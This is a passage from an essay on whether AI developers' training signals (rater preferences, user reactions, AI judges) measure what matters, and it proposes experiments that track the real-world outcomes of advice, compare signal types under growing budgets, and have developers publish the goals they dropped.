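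Despite these gains, a sceptic could still argue that developers chose each signal because they could collect it in bulk. With money, they no longer had to rely on existing records, but they still needed something that a contractor could judge by reading, a user could express by pressing a button, or a program could check quickly. They kept passing over goals whose results appear only months later or that people can't agree on. If the sceptic is right, a larger budget will mostly buy more precise measurements of the same things that were already easy to measure.

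The evidence so far fits both accounts, partly because developers have judged new signals mainly with similar measures. They used raters to assess a model trained on raters' preferences, used users' reactions to help approve a model trained on users' reactions, and now use AI judges to score models trained with AI judges. A better test would measure an outcome that none of the signals use. Researchers could train copies of one model on paid comparisons, user ratings, answer keys and rubrics, with the same budget for each, and then double the budget several times. A month after people asked the copies for advice, the researchers would find out what those people did and whether it turned out well. The optimist would expect these outcomes to keep improving as budgets grew, while the sceptic would expect them to level off even as each copy kept improving on its own signal.

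Such a trial would be small by these companies' standards. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people whose decision turned out well would take about 1,600 users in each group. The delay is a bigger obstacle, because a developer that waits a month for each result can't use the results to guide training that makes thousands of adjustments in the meantime.

A second experiment could spend the same budget on either 100,000 quick comparisons or 1,000 careful reviews by specialists who also check what happened afterwards. If the careful reviews produced the better model, developers would have been relying on quick data out of habit or haste, and could fix the problem by spending differently. If neither produced lasting gains, the sceptic's case would be stronger.

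Developers could also help by listing their goals before collecting data and later publishing which ones they dropped and why. OpenAI abandoned two measures for InstructGPT for different reasons. It could have learned more about harm by paying to find out how customers used a sample of texts, but it had no way to buy a record of what the model believed.
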